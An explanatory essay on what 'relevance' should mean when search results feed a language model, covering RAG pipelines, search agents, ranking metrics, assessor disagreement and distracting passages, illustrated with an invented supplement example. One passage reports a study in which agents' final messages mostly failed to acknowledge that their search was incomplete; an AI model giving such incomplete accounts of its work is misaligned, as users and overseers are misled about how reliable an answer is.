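# Which notion of relevance should decide the evidence an AI system is shown

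## How search results become a model's evidence

Information retrieval is the study of how to find the documents in a large collection that meet someone's need for information. Its central notion is relevance. A search system usually scores documents against a query and lists the highest scorers first. For most of the field's history, a person read that list. Since about 2020, the top results have increasingly gone to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Relevance* that search systems should have a different goal when a language model uses the results.

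The word "relevant" had several meanings before the change and still does. A document can be relevant because it is on the subject of a question, contains an answer (right or wrong), makes a particular model's answer more accurate, or comes from a source that is usually right about such matters. When one document does all of this, it hardly matters which meaning the designers had in mind. It matters when different documents fit different meanings, because the system still has to rank one of them first.

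### From question to cited answer

A language model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training alone, stops at some date, leaves out private files and contains mistakes. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection for passages and places them in the model's input before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the steps in order. To illustrate them, suppose a user asks an assistant, "Does supplement S lower blood pressure?"

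Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages, short stretches of text that it can score one by one, and builds an index of them. For *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, for example, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) cut 100,195 web documents into about 2.77 million passages of at most 250 words each. A crude cut can separate related sentences, putting a trial's result in one passage and the sentence naming the trial in the next.

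The system turns the user's question into a query. It may send the words unchanged or shorten them to keywords. Some systems have a model draft a hypothetical answer and search with that, on the theory that a document looks more like an answer than a question. Tang and colleagues point out the risk that the search will match the invented text whether or not the collection supports it. A draft asserting that the supplement works would probably retrieve pages that assert the same.

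The system then does a first ranking, which must use little computation per passage because it covers the whole collection. One common method, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for passage length. Another, dense retrieval, uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and scores how closely the lists match. Dense retrieval can connect "hypertension" with "high blood pressure", which BM25 can't. BM25 is often the safer choice for names, codes and identifiers, such as a trial's registration number. Many systems run both and merge the results.

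A slower model then reranks the best candidates. For example, monoT5, one of the rerankers that Meng and colleagues tested, reads the query together with one passage and outputs "true" or "false". The probability it gives to "true" becomes the passage's score. Designers tune the first ranking to miss as few relevant passages as possible and the reranker to put the best passages on top. The reranker can only reorder the passages it receives, so it can't recover any that the first ranking dropped.

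Finally, the system adds the few top-ranked passages to the model's input beside the question. The system in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) saves twenty reranked passages per query for later analysis and gives the model five. At this stage, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing duplicates, covering different aspects of the query, preferring recent sources or sources from the right domain, and sending each passage with its source and date. Preferring some sources over others is already a decision about what relevance means. The model then writes its answer and attaches citations to the claims in it.

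### Search agents

In the pipeline above, a designer fixed the order of the steps. A search agent is a language model that chooses as it works whether to search, what query to use, which results to open and when to stop. It usually has one tool that returns a short ranked list of pages with an extract from each, and another that fetches a full page. In the supplement example, an agent might search for the name, find a mention of a trial, and then search for the trial.

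*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents with these two tools on 830 hard factual questions. Each search returned five results, each with an extract of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The median question took 14 to 33 searches, depending on the agent, but the agents opened only one to three pages. By the end, extracts from search results made up 66 to 85 per cent of the text available to the agents, and opened pages made up 2 to 16 per cent. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test built on recent news, also found more searches than page visits across all the models it tested. Although an agent can open any page it chooses, most of what it reads therefore depends on how the search tool ranks results.

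Agents also don't always open the page they need. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), researchers added a wrong hint to the question. An agent built on the model Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer ten times. It had retrieved the page with the right evidence in eight of those runs, but had opened it in only three. An agent built on the model Nemotron gave the hinted answer 21 times without ever retrieving the page. These 31 runs are too few to estimate rates, but they show that an agent can fail to open a page it has retrieved, or fail to retrieve it at all. *Question's Gambit* (2026) tries to prevent the first failure with a prompt warning its agent that a ranking indicates which documents look relevant by their wording, and that only opening a document can establish whether it contains the answer.

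Commercial assistants work similarly. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When an assistant searched, it issued on average between 1.8 queries per prompt (Claude) and 4.6 (Grok), and received between 14 results (DeepSeek) and 43 (ChatGPT). Most results were not cited in the answer. ChatGPT cited about 13 per cent of its results, Grok about 2 per cent and DeepSeek about 34 per cent. The uncited results could still matter. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, in both the donated conversations and controlled tests, between 14 and 53 per cent of the claims were supported by a page that the search had returned but the answer did not cite.

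### What the ranking leaves out

One of the agents that Meng and colleagues tested made about 31 searches per question and received five passages each time. For each question, the ranking rule therefore selected at most about 155 of the 2.77 million passages for the agent to see, or roughly one in 18,000. The number was lower in practice because results repeated.

The rule for choosing evidence can change accuracy a lot even when the model stays the same, judging by results on BrowseComp-Plus, the set of 830 questions behind several of these experiments. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs the questions with a fixed collection of documents so that researchers can change only the search method. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1 per cent with a dense retriever. Meng and colleagues ran a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on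 the same questions with the documents cut into passages. Its accuracy ranged from 41 to 57 per cent across five search methods, and reached 69 per cent when monoT5 reranked the top fifty candidates.

BM25 did worse than the dense retriever in the first of these experiments but was the best of the five in the second. The results differ because BM25 handles long web pages badly with its default settings, and cutting the pages into short passages removes most of the problem. So I would not read the figures as a ranking of search methods.

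Designers build or train all of these search systems to maximise the same quantity when ranking passages, called the retrieval objective. The methods differ in how well they do this. The experiments show that the ranking greatly affects the answer, but they don't compare different objectives, which is the harder problem.

In a study by Liu and colleagues, agents rarely made up for a poor ranking from their own knowledge. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient for the answer and others did not. Agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for those that did not. The questions were deliberately obscure, so stored knowledge could not help much; on a popular supplement it might help more. The agents' queries also affected what they retrieved. All six agents used the same search engine, but the share of answer-containing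 documents they found ranged from 52 to 79 per cent because they wrote different queries.

A list of five search results doesn't show what ranked sixth, and agents often fail to mention that anything is missing. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document in a collection that met some condition. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had to find contradictions among 290,956 short documents. It wrote rules to filter the documents, and 287,809 of them never appeared in its input. In 184 of 200 runs with two OpenAI models, the final message did not acknowledge that the search was incomplete. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in 72 of 100 runs.

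The people who build on these tools may be no better informed. *LiveNewsBench* tested models both in a common set-up and with their developers' own search services. With the developers' services, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 16 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 42 per cent. The researchers could only speculate about the reasons, because the developers disclose little about how these services work.

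### Six passages about one supplement

The rest of the argument uses a small example in which the supplement, the trial and all six passages below are invented. The question is still "Does supplement S lower blood pressure?", and the true answer is no.

| Passage | What it is | Answer it gives |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | An encyclopedia article on the subject | None |
| P2 | A seller's blog that relies on one trial | Yes |
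| P3 | A regulator's review of all the trials | No |
| P4 | A site that copies P2 | Yes |
| P5 | A retraction notice for the trial in P2, which names only the trial number | None |
| P6 | A table of raw trial results | None that a lay reader could make out |

P2 and P4 rely on the same trial, so they are not independent evidence. P5 removes the support for both. It is also the hardest to find, because it mentions neither the supplement nor blood pressure, and a search for those words would miss it. Someone would have to get the trial number from P2 and search for that.

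### Scoring a ranking

Researchers measure how good a ranking is using relevance judgments, which record whether a person or a model considered a passage relevant to a question. These judgments take a lot of work to produce. For BrowseComp-Plus, fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking which documents supported each part of a question and which contained the final answer.

Suppose a search system ranks the six passages in the order P2, P4, P1, P3, P6, P5, and the model receives the top three. A judge, asked only whether each passage is about supplement S and blood pressure, says yes to all but P5. Two measures can be calculated from this ranking and these judgments, and *Retrieval Evaluation*, by Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, defines both as fractions.

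Precision is the fraction of the retrieved passages that are relevant. All three retrieved passages are on the subject, so precision is 3/3, or 1. Recall is the fraction of the relevant passages that the system retrieved. The judge approved five passages and the model received three of them, so recall is 3/5, or 0.6. Both figures depend on where the list stops, so researchers state the cut-off, as in "recall at 3". In the MExAS tests, Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved documents with an average recall of 82 per cent and an average precision of 61 per cent.

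Neither measure takes account of order within the top three, or of one passage being more relevant than another. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, does both. The judge gives each passage a grade. The measure divides each grade by a discount that grows with the passage's position, adds up the results, and compares the total with the best total any ordering could achieve:

DCG at k = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + gₖ/log₂(k+1)

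nDCG at k = (DCG of the actual ranking) / (DCG of the ideal ranking)

Here gᵢ is the grade of the passage in position i. (Some versions use 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which gives high grades more weight.) Suppose the judge gives P3 a 2, because it covers the subject most fully, P5 a 0, and the other four a 1. The top three are P2, P4 and P1, so the DCG is 1/1 + 1/1.58 + 1/2, or 2.13. An ideal ranking puts P3 first, then any two of the passages graded 1, for a DCG of 2/1 + 1/1.58 + 1/2, or 3.13. The nDCG is 2.13/3.13, about 0.68.

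If an engineer improves the system until it returns P3, P2 and P4, the nDCG rises to 1, a perfect score, even though two of the model's three passages rest on a retracted trial. The calculation is correct, but it assumes the judge's grades are right.

A second judge, asked which passages a careful reader would need to get the answer right and to see why P2 is wrong, might pick P3, P5 and P6. By those judgments, the original top three (P2, P4 and P1) would have a precision of 0 and a recall of 0, compared with 1 and 0.6 by the first judge's. Before we can say whether a search system ranks well, we have to decide what to ask the judge, and that requires a rule for which of the six passages the model should see.

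## Topical relevance and the people who judge it

A passage is topically relevant if it is about the subject of the question. Saracevic (2007), a review of how information scientists have used the word "relevance", defines topical relevance as a relation between the topic of a query and the topic of a document, judged by "aboutness". This test doesn't consider whether the document is true, so P2, the blog that relies on a retracted trial, is as much about supplement S and blood pressure as P3, the regulator's review.

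Researchers knew early on that readers want more than topical relevance. In 1959, Brian Vickery distinguished relevance to a subject from relevance to a user. But the tests that shaped search technology over the following decades mostly measured relevance to a subject.

### Why topic became the default

An assessor, the person who records relevance judgments, can judge topical relevance from the question and the document alone. To judge whether the document is useful, the assessor would also need to know what the reader already knows and plans to do. To judge whether it is reliable, the assessor would need to look into its source.

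*Relevance* (Mizzaro, 1997), a history covering about 160 papers, records two arguments about measuring relevance. In 1963 Fairthorne argued that researchers should measure relevance only from the words of the document and the request, because once they allow for individual readers, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. In 1984 Ellis described a "paradox of relevance": the closer researchers get to real relevance, the less they can measure it.

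Search systems favour topic for a similar reason. They work from the words of documents and queries, and matching words is mostly a way of guessing at topic. Saracevic calls the result "weak relevance" and adds that even this is very hard to handle.

People who choose documents for their own work also start with topic, but they consider other criteria too. Saracevic (2007) describes a 1998 study in which Wang and Soergel gave 25 academics and graduate students search results for their own projects. The participants mentioned topic most often as a reason for their choices, followed by orientation, quality and novelty.

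### The Cranfield tests and TREC

The first attempt to compare two search systems stopped because the two sides could not agree on which documents were relevant. Two organisations with rival indexing methods searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests, and each judged the results separately. One found 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but the documents they chose were largely different. Even after considering each other's choices, their rate of agreement was only 30.9 per cent. Saracevic (2008) writes in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* that later researchers concluded they should never use more than one judge per question.

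In the 1950s and 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon's team at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, ran the search tests that set the pattern for later ones. In the first series, the team based each question on a single document and counted a search as successful if it found that document. In the second, researchers who had recently published aeronautics papers wrote down the questions that had led to their research and judged which references were relevant to those questions, after students had done some of the screening.

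The second series produced a set of documents, questions and judgments that other researchers could reuse. The team tried 33 ways of indexing the documents and found, to its surprise, that single words taken from the text worked about as well as any other method. The only improvements came from treating different forms of a word, or true synonyms, as the same. Computers could do that, so the result encouraged automatic word matching.

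Cleverdon's method needed a judgment on every document that might be relevant, which is impossible with millions of them. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, deals with this by pooling. Several research teams run their systems on the same questions, and the organisers merge the top results into one pool per question. An assessor judges only the documents in the pool, and all others count as not relevant.

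One widely used TREC collection, from 2019, has 43 questions and about 8.8 million passages. Its pool contained the top ten passages from each of 75 systems, plus about a hundred more per question found with another tool. Pooling works well if some system in the group finds each relevant passage. But suppose the supplement question were in such a test, and no assessor saw P5, the retraction notice, because none of the systems ranked it near the top. A later system that found P5 would get no credit for it, and would use up a place in its ranking on a passage scored as irrelevant.

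Saracevic lists five assumptions behind relevance judgments of this type: relevance is a matter of topic alone; a document is either relevant or not; each document can be judged independently of the others; judgments don't change over time; and judges agree, or their disagreements don't matter. The studies Saracevic reviewed contradict all five. Yet search systems improved a great deal under tests that relied on these assumptions, which is a fair defence of the tests as engineering tools.

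### Ranking by probability

A system can only estimate which documents an assessor would judge relevant, so it needs a rule for ordering them. The standard rule is the probability ranking principle, which lists documents from the highest estimated probability of relevance to the lowest. BM25 grew out of this approach.

The reasoning is short. If a system shows k documents whose probabilities of relevance are p₁ to pₖ, the number of relevant documents it can expect to show is

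p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

For every k, the k documents with the highest probabilities give the largest possible total, so ranking documents by probability is best wherever the reader stops.

Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds under certain assumptions and fails without them. Cooper, who had earlier defined relevance by logical entailment, had already challenged the principle. Robertson identified the main problem as considering each document independently of the rest. Mizzaro reports a fuller list of assumptions from Gordon and Lenk (1991): a system's scores must be actual probabilities of relevance, those probabilities must be known exactly rather than within a range, and the user's judgments of different documents must be independent of one another.

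A small calculation shows what goes wrong when the last condition fails. Suppose two passages are copies of each other, each with a 0.6 probability of being relevant, and a third passage has a probability of 0.5. A system that follows the principle and has room for two passages will choose the copies, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.6 + 0.5. But the copies are either both relevant or both irrelevant, so the chance of showing at least one relevant passage is only 0.6. With one copy and the third passage, the chance would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8, if their relevance is independent, so that pair is better for a reader who needs only one relevant passage.

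One supplement passage can make another redundant or more useful. P4 adds nothing once the model has P2, while P5 means little until the model has P2 or P4. Goffman argued in 1964 that relevance depends on the relations among documents as well as the relation between a document and a query.

### How far assessors disagree

Two large American studies in 1967 measured how consistently people judge relevance. Cuadra and Katter had 230 psychology students rate nine abstracts against eight short statements of what someone needed to know. The correlation between judges, where 1 would be perfect agreement, ranged from 0.41 to 0.49, depending on their level of training. Rees and Schultz gave 16 documents on diabetes to 153 judges. Agreement ran from 40 per cent among medical librarians who did not do searches to 58 per cent among medical researchers. Each project also found about 40 factors that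 influenced the judgments, including the style and difficulty of the document and how much information the judge had.

Ellen Voorhees later ran the check on TREC itself. For 49 questions from one year's conference, two more assessors judged a sample of the documents that the original assessor had judged. Of the documents that at least one of the three assessors called relevant, 30 per cent were called relevant by all three. This overlap was 33 per cent in a second study, which used another institution's judgments on a later year's questions.

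One of the two imaginary judges of the supplement passages was asked about topic, and the other about what a careful reader would need. Between them they approved all six passages, but they agreed only on P3 and P6, an overlap of 33 per cent. So assessors given the same task can differ about as much as these two, who applied different definitions of relevance.

Newer collections leave assessors even more freedom, because many give only a short query and no description of what the user wants. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight retrieval researchers rejudge the 2019 collection, with two judging each question. The overlap between the new and original judgments was 0.45 to 0.48 on a two-grade scale (relevant or not relevant) and about 0.15 on the full four-grade scale.

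Much of the disagreement was about what the query meant. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling wondering what to expect. The other rejected nearly everything because they imagined someone with medical knowledge who wanted to know only how the two conditions are connected. Both readings are reasonable, and nothing in the query favours either.

In nine cases a passage went from the lowest grade to the highest. Some of these passages never named their subject. An answer to "do goldfish grow", for instance, might refer to the fish only as "it" or "they". Some annotators accepted that the context made the subject clear, while others held that a passage has to stand on its own. The same problem can affect any judgment of topical relevance when systems split documents into passages, because the sentence that establishes the topic may be in a different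 passage.

### Why the rankings stayed stable

Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, argued that researchers could no longer assume in their evaluations that such variation is harmless, when they had hardly studied its effects. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) later examined a wide range of test collections and also found a high level of inconsistency in relevance judgments.

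When researchers did study the effects, though, the results mostly favoured the tests. Voorhees scored 33 systems from one TREC and 74 from another using different assessors' judgments. The scores changed, but the order of the systems changed little. Parry and colleagues got nearly the same result with modern systems. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.897 between the ranking from the original judgments and rankings from mixtures of old and new ones, which means that about one pair of systems in twenty changed places.

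The likely reason is averaging. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, which leaves their ranking unchanged. An odd judgment on one question may help one system and hurt another, but over fifty questions such effects tend to cancel out. In a 1992 study that fits this explanation, Burgin used four sets of judgments on a medical collection and found no noticeable differences in average performance but many on individual queries.

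Someone who asks an assistant one question gets no benefit from the averaging. The ranking of systems can also change with how strict the standard of relevance is. In 2001 Voorhees found that the systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the best at finding generally relevant pages.

Averaging assessors' judgments removes individual quirks but keeps any criterion the assessors share. If they all approve passages for being on topic, their combined judgments will reliably show which system is best at finding such passages, but not whether being on topic is the right criterion.

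### Letting models judge

Parry and colleagues needed eight annotators, each making 1,125 judgments on average, to recheck part of one collection. A language model can do the same work in far less time, but researchers disagree about whether it should.

Voorhees's results are the best argument for replacing human assessors with a model. If assessors can disagree about most of the relevant documents without much changing how the systems rank, a model that disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other ought to be an acceptable substitute.

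This argument depends on the judge's quirks having nothing to do with the systems under test. That is usually a safe assumption when the judge is a person, but much less safe when it is a model, because many of the systems are built from language models or trained on their output. A reranker such as monoT5 already does the judge's job of deciding whether a passage is relevant. If an engineer used the judge as the reranker, with the same instructions, the system would get a nearly perfect score however bad the judge was. A better reranker would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with the judge.

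The 2025 study gives reason for concern about model judges, although it did not test them. When Parry and colleagues replaced the original human judgments with new ones, the systems that used large language models, or had learned from them, changed rank the most. The researchers suspect that developers have gradually fitted their systems to the opinions of the 2019 assessors, partly by training new rankers to imitate ones that had already scored well. A model judge would make this kind of fitting even easier, since developers could consult it at any time.

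They also ranked passages by their own annotators' grades and scored that ranking against the original judgments, as they would score a search system. The annotators' averaged grades gave an nDCG of 0.81 for the top ten passages, while the best automatic systems reach between 0.78 and 0.80. Above that level, a higher score may only mean that a system fits the preferences of the original assessors.

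When the reader is also a model, the process may not involve people at all. One model judges the passages, a ranker learns from its judgments, and another model answers from what the ranker selects. If the judge and the reader both give too much weight to confident blog posts, the ranker will learn to select them, and every score in the system will go up. Only a check against something outside the loop, such as answers that people have verified, could reveal the problem.

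### Relevant papers on another subject

All of this concerns how well people or models apply the topical standard, but the standard itself sometimes gives the wrong result, even when the assessor applies it perfectly.

The best-known case comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist who in 1986 brought together two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other. One set was about Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much, typically in the cold. These papers reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually viscous. The other set was about dietary fish oil, and reported that it made blood less viscous. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson and Smalheiser then found other connections in the same way, and Saracevic notes that clinical tests later confirmed connections derived from this work.

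An assessor judging a paper on fish oil and blood viscosity against the question "What might help with Raynaud's disease?" would correctly mark it off topic. The paper's relevance depends on a second paper that the assessor isn't looking at.

One reply is to define topic more broadly. Soergel, for example, counts a document as topically relevant if it can help to answer the user's question. The fish oil papers and P5 would then qualify. But judging by topic would lose its main advantage, which is that an assessor can recognise a relevant document from the question and the document alone.

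A better defence is that topical search can reach such documents in steps. A search for Raynaud's finds the papers on viscosity, and another for ways to reduce viscosity finds the papers on fish oil. In the same way, an agent that has read P2 can search for its trial number and find P5. But the agent needs something other than topical relevance to choose these searches. A paper on Raynaud's mentions dozens of things besides viscosity, and P2 probably gives no hint that the agent should look for a retraction.

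### Relevance under rival theories

Birger Hjørland, another information scientist, argued that what is relevant to a question depends on which theory of the subject is true. According to Saracevic's summary of a 2002 paper, Hjørland showed that four schools of thought about knowledge (empiricism, rationalism, historicism and pragmatism) each supply a different criterion of relevance.

Suppose some researchers think supplement S acts on the kidneys and others think it acts through gut bacteria. A paper on gut bacteria and blood pressure could be important evidence if the second group is right, but irrelevant if the first is. Careful assessors from the two groups would therefore judge its relevance differently. Averaging their judgments would not help, because they disagree about the scientific question that the search was supposed to inform.

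The argument matters little for a question such as when someone was born, but more where experts disagree about how something works. If a company trains its search system on the judgments of assessors who all hold one theory, the system will tend to leave out evidence for other theories, and users won't know.

Taken literally, though, Hjørland's view would make searching impossible, since people search because they don't yet know which theory is true. They can still look for documents that would matter if any of the serious theories were correct, but then they have to judge how a document would affect the case for each theory, which takes much more than knowing its topic.

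### The six passages ranked by topic

Suppose a dense retriever gives the supplement passages these similarity scores for the question "Does supplement S lower blood pressure?"

| Passage | Score | What the model would get from it |
|---|---|---|
| P1, encyclopedia article | 0.92 | Background, no answer |
| P2, seller's blog | 0.90 | Yes, from a retracted trial |
| P4, copy of the blog | 0.88 | Yes, from the same trial |
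| P3, regulator's review | 0.80 | No, from all the trials |
| P6, table of raw results | 0.55 | Data it would have to interpret |
| P5, retraction notice | 0.10 | A reason to disregard P2 and P4 |

This is a sensible ranking by topic. If there is room for only three passages, the model receives some background and the same false claim twice. If it relies on those passages, its answer will be that the supplement works.

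Giving the model four passages would bring in P3, which is a large improvement. Bringing in P5 would take all six, which is feasible only because the example is so small. In a real collection, thousands of pages about blood pressure or supplements could score between 0.55 and 0.10, so a longer list is not a practical way to reach the retraction notice. The scores also fail the first of Gordon and Lenk's conditions, because a score of 0.92 means that the article closely resembles the question, not that it has a 92 per cent chance of being relevant.

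The seller has a further advantage because it can write its page to match the question customers type, while a regulator reviewing a dozen trials has no reason to do so. Close wording may also affect which side a model's answer favors when the model is shown both.

### What on-topic passages do to a model

P1 makes no claim either way, so it may be the harmless one of the top three, depending on how models respond to on-topic passages that don't contain the answer.

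*The Power of Noise* (2024), by Cuconasu and colleagues, divided irrelevant passages into random ones and distracting ones, which are related to the question in meaning but don't answer it. Only the distracting passages made the answers worse. This is a problem for search designers, because retrievers tend to return distracting passages when they make mistakes.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the two categories with a measurement. They gave a model a question and one passage that did not contain the right answer, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not answer the question. A passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

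distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE, given the question and the passage)

A score near 0 means the model almost always classifies the passage as unhelpful, and a score near 1 means it almost always treats the passage as answering the question. The researchers used four public sets of factual questions and passages from Wikipedia. They removed any passage that contained or implied the correct answer, partly using a model trained to detect implication, so this experiment also relied on some model judgments.

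They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of irrelevant passages: those that discussed a closely related subject, described a hypothetical case with a different answer, mentioned a wrong answer while denying it, or offered a wrong answer as uncertain. The passages on a related subject distracted models the least, and those that offered an uncertain wrong answer were on average the most distracting.

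So on-topic passages do harm mainly when they also contain something the model can mistake for an answer. By this evidence P1 is fairly safe, although it takes a place that P3 could have had. P2 and P4 are riskier because they state a wrong answer without hedging. They also lack the correct answer, so the researchers' procedure would class them as irrelevant.

The researchers then tested whether a distracting passage harms the model's answers when the model also has the correct passage. They paired the correct passage with either a weak distractor (an effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8), in both orders, and averaged the results.

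| Model | Accuracy with the correct passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |

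A hard distractor lowered every model's score by about 6 to 11.5 percentage points. In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said it was a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

As retrieval improves, the irrelevant passages that remain become harder for a model to recognise. Among the irrelevant passages that a retriever returned, those near the top of the list had a higher distracting effect than those further down, and adding a reranker raised the effect in the top positions. The researchers' explanation is that an irrelevant passage can reach the top only if the retriever and the reranker score it as relevant, and whatever misleads them is likely to mislead the answering model too.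 This doesn't mean that designers should use worse search tools, since those would miss more of the correct passages.

The seven models also tended to be misled by the same passages, even though the models came from three different developers. This makes using a different company's model as the judge a weaker remedy for the circularity of model-made judgments.

Within each family, the hard distractors lowered the largest model's score the least, but Llama-3.3-70B still lost 5.9 points. All seven models date from 2024 and the largest is small by current standards, so these figures don't show how much the strongest models of 2026 would lose.

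Training can make models more resistant to distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with the most distracting passages they could find, and half the questions had no correct passage. On test questions from the same set where the input contained no correct passage, this training raised accuracy from 12.8 to 32.0 per cent, while training on ordinary search results raised it only to 21.0 per cent. When the correct passage was present, the model trained on distracting passages did slightly worse than the one trained on ordinary results, at 59.8 against 62.4 per cent. The untrained model scored 56.7 per cent.

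## Passages that contain an answer, and passages that are evidence for one

A search system could rank passages by whether they contain an answer, since people who ask a question usually want one. For "Does supplement S lower blood pressure?", this ranking would put P2, P3 and P4 at the top, because each states an answer, and drop P1, the encyclopedia article that came first by topic. But two of those three answers are wrong, and P5, the retraction notice that explains why, would stay at the bottom because it doesn't answer the question.

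P5 is still evidence about the answer. Information scientists and philosophers have tried to define relevance broadly enough to include passages like it, first with logic and then with probability.

### Relevance as part of a proof

In 1971 William Cooper defined relevance by logical entailment. *Evaluation*, a chapter of van Rijsbergen's textbook on information retrieval, sets out the definition for yes-or-no questions. Each question has two "component statements", one for each answer. For "Is hydrogen a halogen element?" these are "Hydrogen is a halogen element" and "Hydrogen is not a halogen element". A premise set is any group of stored sentences from which one of the component statements logically follows. It is minimal if removing any one of its sentences would break the inference. A stored sentence is logically relevant if it belongs to a minimal premise set for either statement, and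 a document is relevant if it contains such a sentence.

Suppose a collection contains these three sentences:

1. Supplement S consists entirely of compound K.
2. Nothing that consists entirely of compound K lowers blood pressure.
3. Supplement S costs twelve dollars a bottle.

Sentences 1 and 2 together entail that supplement S does not lower blood pressure. Neither does so alone, so the pair is minimal and both sentences are relevant. The sentence about the price is not relevant, because adding it to the pair leaves the inference valid but makes the set larger than the inference needs. If the definition didn't require a minimal set, every sentence in the collection would count as relevant, since adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid.

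Sentence 1 doesn't mention blood pressure, and sentence 2 doesn't mention the supplement. A search for an answer or a close topical match could miss them, as it could miss Swanson's papers on fish oil. Cooper's definition includes the two sentences because it covers what sentences imply in combination.

The definition gives bad results for collections that contain contradictions. In standard logic, a contradiction entails every statement. The claim in P2 and the denial in P3 therefore together entail that hydrogen is a halogen, which would make both passages relevant to the question about hydrogen. Requiring premise sets to be consistent solves this problem.

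Retractions are harder to fit into a deductive definition of relevance. P5 matters because it removes a reason to believe that the supplement works, but in deductive logic, adding a premise can't undo a conclusion that already follows. P6, the table of raw results, doesn't fit either, because a trial on a few hundred people can't prove what a supplement does in general.

### Relevance as a change in probability

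According to Mizzaro, Patrick Wilson argued in 1973 that a definition of relevance needs probability and inductive logic as well as deduction. Inductive logic deals with evidence that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Wilson's own notion of relevance, situational relevance, also took account of the reader's knowledge and goals.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, give the usual probabilistic definitions. H is a hypothesis, E is a piece of evidence and θ is what the reader already knows:

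E confirms H if P(H | E, θ) > P(H | θ)

E disconfirms H if P(H | E, θ) < P(H | θ)

E is irrelevant to H if P(H | E, θ) = P(H | θ)

So E is relevant whenever learning it should change the probability of H, in either direction.

Let H be the claim that supplement S lowers blood pressure, and suppose a reader starts by giving H a probability of 0.20. Suppose also that the result reported in P2 would be four times as likely if H were true as if it were false. By Bayes's theorem, the reader multiplies the odds of H by four, from 0.25 (0.20/0.80) to 1, which is a probability of 0.50.

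The other passages need similar assumptions. The regulator's verdict in P3 is ten times as likely if the supplement doesn't work as if it does, and the regulator has already taken the trial in P2 into account. The results in P6 come from another trial and are three times as likely if the supplement doesn't work. P5 reports that the data in P2's trial were fabricated, so the trial is no evidence either way.

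| Passage | Answer it states | Probability of H if read first (starting at 0.20) | Probability of H if read after P2 (starting at 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, encyclopedia article | None | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| P2, seller's blog | Yes | 0.50 | – |
| P3, regulator's review | No | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| P4, copy of the blog | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P5, retraction notice | None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P6, raw results | None | 0.08 | 0.25 |

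P4 contains an answer but adds nothing to P2, because it is a copy. P5 contains no answer, but reading it after P2 lowers the probability from 0.50 back to 0.20. If the reader sees P5 first, the probability doesn't change, so P5 is irrelevant by the definition above. A ranker that scores each passage separately also scores P5 without P2, so it has no basis for ranking P5 above P1.

Some philosophers think this is a fault in the definition. *Ideal evidence, relevance and second-order probabilities* argues that evidence can be relevant without raising or lowering the probability of a hypothesis, because it can alter the background assumptions instead. In the standard example, someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, and still gives it 0.5 after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. The tosses were surely relevant, since a short run of heads would now hardly change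 this person's estimate. Similarly, when P5 comes first, it leaves the probability at 0.20 but stops P2 from raising it later.

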